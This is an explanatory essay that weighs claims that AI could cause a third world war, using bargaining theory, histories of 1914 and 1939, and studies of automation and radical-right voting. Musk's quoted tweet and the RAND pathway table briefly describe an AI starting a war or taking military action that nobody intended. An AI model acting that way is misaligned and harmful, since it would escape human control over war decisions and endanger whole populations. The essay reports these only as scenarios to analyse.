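# Whether Artificial Intelligence Raises the Risk of a Third World War, and Whether International Dialogue Can Lower It

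## The claim that AI could cause a world war, and how scholars explain war

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could help cause a third world war reached a wide public in 2017, mainly through two business leaders. Jack Ma, then chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, expected the danger to come from the social pain of automation. Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, expected it to come from states competing for the lead in AI. Researchers on war and security have since described these and several other routes to war in more detail. The usual proposals for lowering the danger are international dialogue, ethical rules for military AI, and openness about what each country is building.

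### Ma's warning and Musk's

Ma made his best-known statement in a CNBC interview on 20 June 2017. The Independent quoted him as saying that "the first technology revolution caused World War I", that the second had caused World War II, and that the world was now in the third. Segarra (2017), in *Jack Ma*, reported a more careful sentence from the same interview, that the third revolution "may cause the Third World War". Ma thus treated the two past cases as fact and the future one as a possibility. Whether he was right about the past wars is a separate question from whether technology could lead to war in the way he had in mind.

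That route starts with jobs. Ma expected AI and robots to destroy many and create many others, but he doubted that people would be ready for the new ones. In April 2017 he had already warned of decades of pain as the internet disrupted the economy. In January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, he said that new technology was bound to create social problems, although he trusted it to do good on the whole, according to the South China Morning Post's *Technological revolution could plunge us into another world war*. He thought that people's worries would turn into real trouble if they were managed badly.

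His remedies follow from this diagnosis. He told heads of government to "move fast" and to repair the roof while it still worked. He wanted schools to teach imagination, since machines would always calculate better than children. At Davos he called for overhauling the world economy so that more people could benefit from globalisation, and he had earlier dismissed talk of goods "Made in China" or "Made in America" as out of date. These education and economic policies would help if the trouble begins with lost livelihoods, but they would do little about a military contest between governments.

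Ma also gave a gentler version of the claim in a speech in New York on 20 September 2017. He repeated that the first two technological revolutions had caused the first two world wars, and then said that the third war "should be against poverty, disease and environment pollutions", as WRAL TechWire reported. Here "war" is a figure of speech for an effort he hoped states might make together.

Musk wrote on Twitter on 4 September 2017: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). He named China and Russia, and expected every country with strong computer science to join them. He was responding to a news article about Vladimir Putin, who had told students three days earlier that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". That line was reported much more widely than the rest of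 Putin's remarks. According to the Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), he also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with others. He was speaking at a "science lesson" for the start of the Russian school year (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*), so his remark was hardly a declaration of military policy.

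In a second message the same day, Musk wrote that an AI might start the war without any decision by a country's leaders, if it judged a pre-emptive strike to be the most likely way to win. Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) printed both messages together, and readers have tended to confuse them since, although the earlier one was about people deciding to go to war over AI. Neither scenario has much to do with unemployment, and Ma's schools and open markets would not prevent either.

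### What counts as a world war, and as a higher risk

A world war is a war in which several great powers fight on opposing sides across more than one region. A great power is a state able to fight a major war far from home; today these are mainly the United States, China and Russia. The wars that began in 1914 and 1939 fit this definition, but the Korean War does not, because the fighting stayed in one region even though American and Chinese troops fought each other. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be a great-power war from its first day, but would become a world war only if it spread to other regions. AI could therefore make some wars more likely without much changing the chance of a world war.

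The claim that AI "raises the risk" of a world war means that such a war is more likely over a given period with AI than it would be in an otherwise similar world without it. If, hypothetically, the chance over thirty years were 10 per cent without AI and 12 per cent with it, AI would add two percentage points, and most of the danger would exist without it. AI may also prevent some wars, for instance by giving leaders a more accurate picture of the other side, so a researcher could trace a convincing route from AI to war and still misjudge its net effect. The use of AI weapons in a war also does not show that AI caused the war.

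By this standard, Musk's claim is weaker than it sounds. He ranked AI rivalry first among the possible causes of a third world war, which could be true even if such a war were very unlikely. He also did not give a figure for how much AI adds to the risk.

### War as a failed bargain

Several steps separate lost jobs or a technological race from a war, and political scientists have a standard tool for checking them, called the bargaining model of war. It starts from the puzzle that war harms everyone who fights it, even though the loser could usually have given up the same territory or made the same concession beforehand and spared both sides the harm. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war must therefore show not only why fighting looked attractive, but also what stopped the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred.

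Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 10 in lives, money and destruction whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so each prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40. Because the two shares add up to 100, any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better than war for both. Fearon's own example sets the loss at 20 a side, which widens the range to between 30 and 70.

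In general, let the prize be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability p, and let the costs of war be a for A and b for B. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both sides prefer peace whenever A's share of the prize lies between p − a and p + b. That range has width a + b, the combined cost of the war. The costs are measured relative to the prize's value, so two states that care intensely about the prize have low costs in this sense even if the war would be terrible.

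Changing the numbers gives some results that contradict common claims about AI and war. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the range moves from 40–60 to 60–80 but stays the same width. A state that gains a military lead, through AI or by other means, can expect a better settlement, but the lead alone gives neither side a reason to fight. If A's chance stays at 50 per cent and each side would lose 2 from war instead of 10, the range shrinks to 48–52 but does not disappear. If war would destroy far more than the prize is worth, as a nuclear war would, almost any settlement is better than fighting. Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), and doubted that even very advanced AI would end this mutual vulnerability.

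Fearon used the same reasoning against several familiar explanations of war. One is that no world government exists to stop states from fighting. Another is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. These pressures are real and can produce arms races, but they don't explain why rivals who could see war coming did not settle. Musk's warning has the same gap, since competition for AI superiority is a rivalry, and most rivalries never end in war.

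The model depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Leaders must not enjoy gambling with the survival of their state, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The prize must also be divisible.

### Why bargains fail

*Private information* is what each government knows about its own forces, plans and willingness to fight that the other does not. If both are too hopeful, the range of settlements they would both accept disappears. In the example with costs of 10, suppose each side puts its own chance of victory at 65 per cent. Each then values war at 55 and will accept no less, so together they demand 110 when there is only 100 to share.

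Fearon's main contribution was to explain why the two sides often cannot learn each other's strength and resolve just by talking. Each wants to avoid war but also wants a good deal, so a weak state gains by pretending to be strong and a hesitant one by pretending to be determined. Since everyone knows this, words alone do little to convince the other side. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted in a cable that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin had already dismissed such warnings as bluff. To be believed, a government must do something that a bluffer would not risk, such as mobilising troops, and such a step can itself bring war closer.

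States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew better how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and proof would have revealed Japan's plan. A government with a secret AI capability may be in the same position, which could make it harder for dialogue to prevent a war over AI.

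War can break out even when two sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. Whoever wins, A would lose 10 by fighting, and B would lose either 10 or 40. A doesn't know which, and thinks the two equally likely. A demands a share, which B must accept or fight over. If A demands 60, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if it would lose 40 by fighting. Otherwise there will be a war, which is worth 40 to A on average. Demanding 90 therefore gives A an average of 65, so A can make the larger demand and accept an even chance of war without making a mistake.

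*Commitment problems.* A deal may also fail because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. The most important case for AI is a change in power that both sides see coming. Suppose that A is weak now but will be much stronger in five years. A would gladly promise not to demand more later, but nobody could hold it to the promise. B has to weigh a war now, at good odds, against a long series of worse settlements later. If B's expected loss of power is large compared with the damage from fighting, B attacks. This is a preventive war, begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It can happen even if neither side is hostile or badly informed. Fearon stresses that B may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

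A related difficulty arises when striking first gives a state a large advantage. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. He thinks such an advantage rarely causes a war by itself. More often, it narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep, which makes other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

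A rising state may be able to avert the danger by giving up some of its new strength or sharing its source. Putin's offer to share Russian know-how on AI would work this way if other governments could rely on it, but it is unclear whether they could.

*Indivisible stakes.* Some prizes seem impossible to split. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was set off by a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which the candidates could not share. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much, since governments can usually pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two states could settle even a throne by a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result.

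Read literally, Putin's line about the ruler of the world describes a prize that cannot be shared. If governments came to believe it, they would find the lead in AI very hard to bargain over, and the number of leaders who believed it would then matter more than whether it was true.

*Misperception.* Leaders often reason badly from what they know, though the explanations so far assume that they reason well. Fearon cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who attributed the optimism that precedes wars to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". Complexity can also lead to error. Military analysts in two countries may have the same facts about a new technology and still reach different conclusions about what it would do in battle. AI is an obvious candidate for such disagreement, because no two great powers have yet fought each other with their current AI systems.

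*Leaders' private interests.* The people who order a war seldom bear all of its harm, and some of them benefit from it. Fearon left this out of his model, though he said he thought it very important in practice. Suppose that the leader of one state expects a war to keep him in office, and that this is worth an extra 25 to him. War is now worth 40 + 25 = 65 to him and still 40 to the other side. These add up to 105, so no division of 100 satisfies both. When a leader starts a war or a confrontation to distract the public from trouble at home, scholars call it a diversionary war. Ma's route from social pain to world war needs a step of this kind, because angry workers do not by themselves prevent two governments from reaching a deal.

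The model describes two sides in one dispute. A world war also needs a second stage, in which other great powers join and the fighting spreads to new regions. Similar reasoning applies to that stage, because governments know what they would fight for as allies but misjudge what other governments would fight for. In 1914, Germany misjudged Britain at least as much as it misjudged Russia.

### Six pathways from AI to war

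In 2025, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research organisation, published the fullest short list of ways AI might contribute to a war, in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. They think it unlikely that any of the six would directly trigger a major war. Their list covers Ma's warning and both of Musk's. The table pairs each pathway with the reason bargaining would have broken down if that pathway led to war. The pairings are based on the model above and are not part of the RAND list.

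| Pathway | What AI would do | Why no deal would prevent the war |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the balance of power | Give a state advantages that persuade its leaders that aggression would now succeed | Private information or misperception: the other side does not believe in the advantage and refuses to concede |
| Preventive war | Make leaders fear that a rival will soon gain a large military or economic advantage | Commitment problem |
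| Lower costs of aggression | Reduce the human and material losses that a state expects from war | No reason of its own; the range of acceptable deals narrows |
| Social upheaval | Cause economic and social disruption, which leaders try to deflect by aggression abroad | Leaders' private interests |
| Accidental actions | Take military action that nobody intended, through a fault or a loss of control | No bargain precedes the incident; private information then makes it hard for either side to show that it was an accident |
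| Distorted decisions | Give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice through decision-support systems, software that informs or advises a human who decides | Misperception |

Cheaper war differs from the other five entries because by itself it gives neither side a reason to refuse a settlement. It matters because it makes the other five more likely to prevent one. When a war would cost each side 10, overconfidence rules out a settlement only if each side believes it has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. When a war would cost each side 2, the threshold falls to 52 per cent. An error by an intelligence service or a piece of software that would have been harmless in the first case can therefore rule out a settlement in the second.

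## Whether earlier technological revolutions caused the world wars

Ma's warning about AI depends on a claim about the past that the dates do not support. He repeated the claim at Davos in 2019, saying that the First World War "was because of the first technology revolution", according to Retail Gazette's *Alibaba’s Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* (2019).

Historians usually place the first industrial revolution, which brought steam power, textile machinery and cheap iron, between about 1760 and 1840. The second, which brought steel, electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine, ran from about 1870 to 1914. The third, in electronics and computing, began between the 1950s and the 1970s. By these dates, the First World War began more than seventy years after the first revolution ended, and the Second World War, which Ma attributes to the second revolution,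 began 25 years after that revolution ended.

A more generous reading would pair the First World War with the second industrial revolution, which led up to it. That leaves the Second World War without a revolution, and the first industrial revolution has to be paired with a different war. The most likely candidate is the series of wars against France from 1792 to 1815, but those grew out of a political revolution in Paris, and their armies still marched on foot. The Seven Years' War of 1756–63 also meets the definition of a world war, since the great powers of the day fought in Europe, North America and India, but it began before the factories of the first industrial revolution.

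In January 2017 Ma said that every technological revolution "takes about 50 years" and that the next thirty would be critical (World Economic Forum, *These 3 trends will define your future, says Jack Ma*, 2017). That puts the start of his third revolution in the late 1990s, decades later than the usual date, whereas the Forum filed the talk under "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Fifty-year revolutions are also hard to match one by one with two world wars that began 25 years apart.

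Particular technologies may still have helped to cause the war of 1914, even if the scheme as a whole fails.

### Railway timetables

An army's strength at the front in 1914 depended on how quickly trains could deliver its reservists, horses and guns. According to HistoryNet, each German army corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 280 trains, and the army was to have 56 corps. Germany's war plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. Germany would leave its eastern border thinly defended, send most of its troops to defeat France, and only then turn on Russia. Every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan harder to carry out.

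The crisis began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and Russia, with French support, backed Serbia. On 24 and 25 July Russian leaders agreed to prepare secretly for mobilisation. The Germans noticed, and on 28 July their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that the military position was worsening daily. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war two days later. Taylor (1969), in *War by Timetable*, concluded that the war had been "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

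If he was right, a technology did take the decision away from the politicians. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a long exchange of essays on the question. In it, Marc Trachtenberg argued that Russian leaders knew what they were risking, since they would not have hidden their preparations if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while such measures went ahead.

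Trachtenberg also doubted that mobilisation had cut short a negotiation that would otherwise have succeeded. The continental governments had given very little thought to what a settlement might contain. Fear of war was also their main reason to compromise, so he saw no separate, peaceful diplomacy for the generals to override.

The plans were less rigid than the word "timetable" suggests. The history *War Planning* describes anxious and poorly informed planners who kept revising their work and sometimes improvised major changes. In *War by train timetable*, Ham judges that trains already on the move would have been difficult to stop, though "not technically impossible". Railways put Germany at a disadvantage if it delayed, and they left everyone less time to think. But they do not explain why Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia, or why Germany agreed to support it.

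### Faith in the offensive

Another argument is that mistaken beliefs about the new weapons helped cause the First World War. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, pointed out that machine guns, repeating rifles, barbed wire and railways all favoured the defender, as recent wars in South Africa and Manchuria had shown. Yet between 1892 and 1913 every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected war to be a "brief storm".

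The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove with arithmetic that faster-firing guns helped the attack. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. Foch did not account for attackers having to cross open ground while defenders shoot from cover.

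Governments that believe attackers have the advantage expect to lose less in a war, so they will accept fewer settlements to avoid one. They also have more reason to move first and to fear even a small future loss of strength. Van Evera considered this belief, the "cult of the offensive", a principal cause of the First World War because it aggravated so many other dangers.

The quotations he collected leave little doubt that officers and politicians praised the offensive. Scholars disagree more about what the men who took Germany to war privately believed. Drawing on newer historical research, Lieber (2007) argued in *The New History of World War I* that German leaders did not misjudge modern warfare, had no bold blueprint for quick victory, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. Trachtenberg's objection also applies here, because a strong incentive to move quickly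 does not prove that leaders lost control.

The disagreement affects a popular comparison with AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the mistaken belief before 1914 that attackers had the advantage as a warning, and finds a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first. If Lieber is right, the precedent is weaker than the article suggests. Even if Van Evera is right, the fault lay with a false belief about technology, since leaders who understood the machine gun would have had less reason to attack.

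### The naval race

AI Frontiers lists the naval race between Britain and Germany as a contributing factor in the First World War, and reports that Britain launched 29 capital ships (the largest class of warship) and Germany 17 between 1908 and 1912. Britain depended on seaborne trade and imported much of its food, so a strong hostile fleet across the North Sea threatened it more directly than any dispute over a distant colony could.

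German leaders had chosen to compete with Britain at sea years before the new technology arrived, though. Foreign Secretary Bernhard von Bülow defended Germany's second naval bill in December 1899, saying that Germans would be "either the hammer or the anvil" in the coming century. Britain did not launch HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that gave the race its name, until 1906. Its design made older battleships obsolete, which reset the competition and made it more expensive.

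The naval race helps explain why Britain and Germany ended up on opposite sides, and so why a European war became a world war. It explains less about why fighting broke out in the Balkans. Britain was also comfortably ahead in ships and did not need a war to keep its lead.

### Inequality and empire

In 1902 the English economist John Hobson traced imperialism to domestic inequality. He argued that workers were too poor to buy all that industry could produce, so the rich could not invest all their savings profitably at home. They invested abroad instead and called on their governments to protect the investments by force. Several governments doing this at once would come into conflict. *Inequality, Foreign Investment, and Imperialism Prior to World War I* (Hauner, Milanovic and Naidu, 2017) tested the argument with modern data and found that it stands up "reasonably well".

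Hobson's theory is the closest to Ma's of the theories about 1914, because industrial technology had helped to make the fortunes it describes. But Hobson thought the trouble started with the savings of the rich, while Ma worries about people who lose their jobs.

The early steps have decent support. The richest tenth owned about 92 per cent of all wealth in Britain, 84 per cent in France and 78 per cent in the United States. The three countries ranked in the same order by net foreign assets, which came to between 150 and 180 per cent of a year's national output in Britain and 112 per cent in France, while the United States was a net debtor. Between 1870 and 1913, British investors could earn nearly 1.9 percentage points a year more on foreign bonds than on domestic ones.

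To examine whether foreign investment led to larger armed forces, Hauner and colleagues compared six countries over the same years, using 184 yearly observations. When a country's net foreign assets rose by an amount equal to 10 per cent of its output, the share of its population in the armed forces rose by about 0.05 percentage points. Britain's average share was 0.88 per cent, so the increase is noticeable but small. They call the correlations only suggestive, because the data are patchy and causation could run in several directions. For instance, a strong navy might encourage people to invest overseas.

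*Did inequality cause the First World War?* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a pseudonymous blog post on economic history, disputes nearly every step of the argument. Less than a fifth of British foreign investment went to the dependent colonies, and about four fifths of French and German investment went to Europe, the United States and Latin America. Investors evidently did not need their own government to rule a place before they invested there. French savers invested in British-controlled Egypt and South Africa in the same years that Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. Hauner and colleagues can partly answer this, since their argument covers trade routes and debts as well as colonies.

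Hauner and colleagues are less able to explain the last step, from imperial rivalry to war. The powers had settled their worst colonial disputes by 1914. Pseudoerasmus cites the historians Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig, who found that German leaders did not consult leading bankers or the heads of heavy industry before deciding on war. Financiers had a great deal to lose from a war. Hauner and colleagues acknowledge that the war might have come at another time, or "perhaps not at all".

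### Fear of Russia, and other explanations for 1914

Historians have never agreed on why the First World War began, and Robert Jervis, in his introduction to the essays on 1914, was confident that no agreement would ever last long. Most explanations still centre on political decisions. One familiar explanation is that leaders made a series of bad judgements. The National Interest's *The Great War* includes among these Germany's support for the Austrian ultimatum to Serbia and Russia's premature order to mobilise.

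The German historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. He argued that its leaders were worried about instability at home and wanted to fight before Russia completed its rearmament in 1917. The first motive would make the war partly diversionary, as Ma's argument requires. Trachtenberg went back to Fischer's documents and concluded that domestic pressure had not driven German policy. Stephen Schuker defended most of Fischer's readings in a reply to Trachtenberg in the volume by Jervis and colleagues.

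The evidence from Russia is clearer. In 1913 Mikhail Rodzianko, the president of its parliament, told the tsar that war would "increase the prestige of the imperial power". But Rodzianko did not decide whether Russia went to war, and the war minister was privately warning the foreign minister how weak the army was.

The second motive has wider support. Trachtenberg agreed that Germany was thinking of preventive war, though he saw similar thinking in Paris and St Petersburg. Dale Copeland, another contributor, thought the resemblance was misleading because France and Russia would have preferred peace but expected an attack within days, while Germany wanted to fight before its position declined. Schuker objected that nobody in Berlin had evidence that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. Jervis still thought the German fear was reasonable.

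This was a commitment problem, because Russia could not prove that it would be a peaceful neighbour in 1917. Technology contributed to it, since the railways Russia was building towards its western border would have let it mobilise faster and undermined Germany's Schlieffen Plan. The evidence for this link between industry and the war is stronger than the evidence for any link through lost jobs.

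### From the Depression to 1939

Ma's mechanism fits the Second World War better, because mass unemployment did come before it. By 1933 Germany had six million people out of work, about a third of its workforce. Economists have measured how much the slump helped Adolf Hitler's Nazi party.

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compares a thousand districts and a hundred cities across the four elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis won a larger share of the vote in places where spending cuts and tax rises had been harsher. Those places also had relatively high death rates, which the study uses as a measure of suffering.

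*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) studies the collapse of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931. Danatbank had lent one textile company the equivalent of 80 per cent of the bank's own capital. The company had hidden large losses from speculation, and when it went bankrupt, the bank failed too. Because German firms tended to stay with the same bank for years, the failure hit some cities much harder than others. The study used records of 5,610 companies and their banks to identify the cities hit hardest.

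Incomes fell by 14 per cent in the average city and by a further 7.8 percentage points in cities tied to Danatbank. Between September 1930 and July 1932, exposure to the bank raised the Nazi vote by up to 2.9 percentage points, about 15 per cent of the party's average gain. In towns with a history of antisemitism, it raised the vote by 6 points. Before the bank failed, the cities tied to it had been no more inclined to vote Nazi than others, so it is unlikely that they were simply more extreme to begin with.

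Hardship alone does not explain the surge in the Nazi vote. Dresdner Bank's collapse did similar economic damage to Danatbank's, but the Nazi vote did not surge in the same way. Newspapers had singled out Danatbank and its Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the Nazis used the crisis as supposed proof that Jews controlled finance. Doerr and colleagues note that the unemployed tended to vote Communist, while better-off Germans moved to the Nazis after 1930. The people in the position Ma worries about were therefore not the party's main recruits.

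Neither shock was technological. Germany's banks had too little capital and relied on short-term deposits that foreigners withdrew. The gold standard limited what the central bank could lend, and a dispute with France over war reparations blocked outside help. States that had borrowed heavily then cut spending when the lending stopped. Machines replacing workers are not part of this account, so the studies show what severe economic distress can do, but not that technology will cause it. That question requires separate evidence from research on automation and voting.

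Several steps also separated the Nazi vote from the war. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, and Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 because conservative politicians agreed to appoint him. He had set out his plans to conquer land in eastern Europe in the 1920s, before the Depression. By the time he invaded Poland in 1939, Germany was short of workers, so he had little reason to use war to distract the unemployed. The United States had suffered a comparably deep slump without electing anyone like him. And the war in Asia began with Japan's invasion of China, which German voters did not cause.

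### What two wars can prove

Ma picked two great wars and looked for a technology that came before each. A fair test would also count the periods of rapid technological change that passed without such a war. Europe had no general war between 1815 and 1914, although factories, railways, steamships and the telegraph transformed it. Revolutions spread across the continent in 1848, after years of hunger and distress among craftsmen undercut by machines, but no general war followed. Europe's mid-century wars stayed limited, and the century's deadliest conflict, the Taiping rebellion of 1851–64, took place inside China, which had barely begun to industrialise.

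Since 1945, electronics and computing have changed work at least as thoroughly as the two earlier technological revolutions did, and no third world war has followed. The great powers have not fought one another directly in that time, unless one counts China as a great power when its troops fought American troops in Korea. Nuclear weapons may have kept the peace, so this does not prove that computers are safe.

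Some wars would also overlap with technological revolutions by chance. If the third revolution began in 1960, the three together cover about 190 of the 266 years from 1760 to 2026, so a war starting at random in that time would have roughly a seven in ten chance of starting during one of them. Of the two wars Ma cites, the First World War began in the last year of the second revolution, and the Second World War began in the gap between the second and third.

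Ma's law also rests on something closer to one case than two, because the two wars are connected. Levy and Vasquez write in their overview of research on 1914 that the first "set the stage" for Hitler and for the second. Without the defeat of 1918 and the reparations that followed, the German crisis of 1931 would have been very different.

The record better fits the narrower claim that new technology makes war more likely when it quickly shifts power between rivals or leads them to think that attacking will be easy. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) found support for the second condition in Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, where war was more likely when conquest was easy or seemed easy. Economic distress from any source can also help an aggressive party gain power if the party has someone to blame and politicians are willing to let it in.

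## From lost jobs and social unrest to war

Lost jobs could lead to a world war only through a series of steps. AI would have to put many people out of work, or keep them from finding it. They would have to resent it, and their resentment would have to strengthen nationalist or extreme politicians. A leader would then have to see some benefit in a confrontation abroad, and the confrontation would have to grow into a war between great powers. Sabin's *Alibaba Founder's Theory on A.I. Causing WW III Has Historical Support* reports that Ma thought in 2017 that this process had already begun, and that people were "already unhappy" because AI had killed many jobs. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps but much weaker for those closer to war.

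### American jobs at the end of 2026

American employers have begun to blame AI for some job cuts. Economists at Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, a small fraction of the well over a million people whom American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss each month. The monthly number has varied widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps its own count, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all the cuts that employers announced that month, but only 1,265 in October.

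Such counts can be too low because they leave out companies that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. Goldman's model put AI's net effect in June 2026 at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries it affects. The counts can also be too high because some executives may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. AI also creates work. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are complete.

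Slower hiring may matter more than layoffs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth between 2005 and 2019 would have predicted. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the expected number at about 33.4 million, so the gap is roughly 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers do not attribute the whole gap to AI. Interest rates rose in the same period, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

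The US unemployment rate was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall from the previous month to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the rate may understate the damage, but retirement and lower immigration also shrink a labour force. People with jobs had a grievance too, because hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent in a year while prices had risen by 3.7 per cent. Still, unemployment was far lower than in Germany in 1933, when a third of the workforce was unemployed.

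*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman as saying in August that the effects of AI on hiring were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". The industries were mainly marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. By late October a Goldman memo had added finance, telecommunications and administrative services. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, among people who lose their jobs, those aged 35 and over have suffered most, and that finding new work takes about five weeks longer. Young people have a different problem, because where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements open to beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026 (Irwin and Brown).

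These are early figures. Only a quarter of American workplaces used AI in late 2026, and the technology is improving quickly, so displacement could become much worse within a few years. For now, job loss, the first step of Ma's route, has happened in some occupations but not across the economy.

### Robots and the radical right

The best evidence on how such losses affect politics comes from industrial robots, which spread through factories from the early 1990s. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 elections in fourteen Western European countries up to 2016. It estimated each region's exposure to robots from the industries the region had specialised in before robots spread. A region that made cars was more exposed than one that depended on tourism, because carmakers later installed many more robots.

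A simple comparison of regions could mislead, since a local boom might lead firms to buy robots and also change how people vote. Anelli and his co-authors therefore predicted each country's robot use from robot use in other European countries, which local conditions could not have caused. They also compared regions only with others in the same country and the same election, so that a national scandal or recession would not distort the result.

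When a region's exposure rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much regions typically differ from the average, the vote share of radical-right parties rose by 1.8 percentage points. That was a large gain for parties that won 5.7 per cent on average, although it amounted to fewer than one voter in fifty.

Anelli and colleagues also looked at about 98,000 individual voters. For each one, they estimated which job a person of that age, sex and education would probably have had in the same region before robots were introduced. This method includes people who never got a factory job in the first place, so it is more relevant to the hiring gap of 2026 than a study of layoffs would be. People more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract. They were also more anxious, less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence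 politics, which supports the claim that displacement leads to grievance.

The same researchers later compared a voter more exposed to automation than three quarters of the sample with one less exposed than three quarters. The more exposed voter was 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right, whose average support was around 5 per cent, according to Bocconi University, where all three worked. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that the result held when they allowed for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and globalisation. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told Dolan (2022) that nobody should read it as the main explanation for these parties' success. Exposure also raised support for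 the radical left, but by less.

Anelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers who lose out to machines vote for nationalists rather than the left, even though other surveys have found that people in jobs at risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality. Voters doubt that indebted governments can afford to compensate them. Trade unions, which used to connect factory workers with the left, have lost members as factories have shed jobs. People also tend to want protection from foreign trade after losing work, even when trade had nothing to do with it. In one experiment that the paper cites, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when a company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was merely "restructuring". People can therefore blame foreigners for job losses caused by machines, as Ma's route requires.

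Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots had helped Donald Trump win the American presidential election of 2016. Across 3,108 counties, they compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012 with the growth in robot use between 2011 and 2015. Without adjustment, the Republican gain was 1.3 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of growth in robot use than in one at the 25th. Adjusting for population, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states reduced the gap to about 0.4 points. An estimate based on where industries were located in 1980, which recent local events could not have affected, raised it to about 0.9 points.

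A further check used robot adoption in Europe. With all the adjustments in place, European adoption hardly predicted which American counties had become more exposed, and the resulting estimate was too imprecise to support any conclusion.

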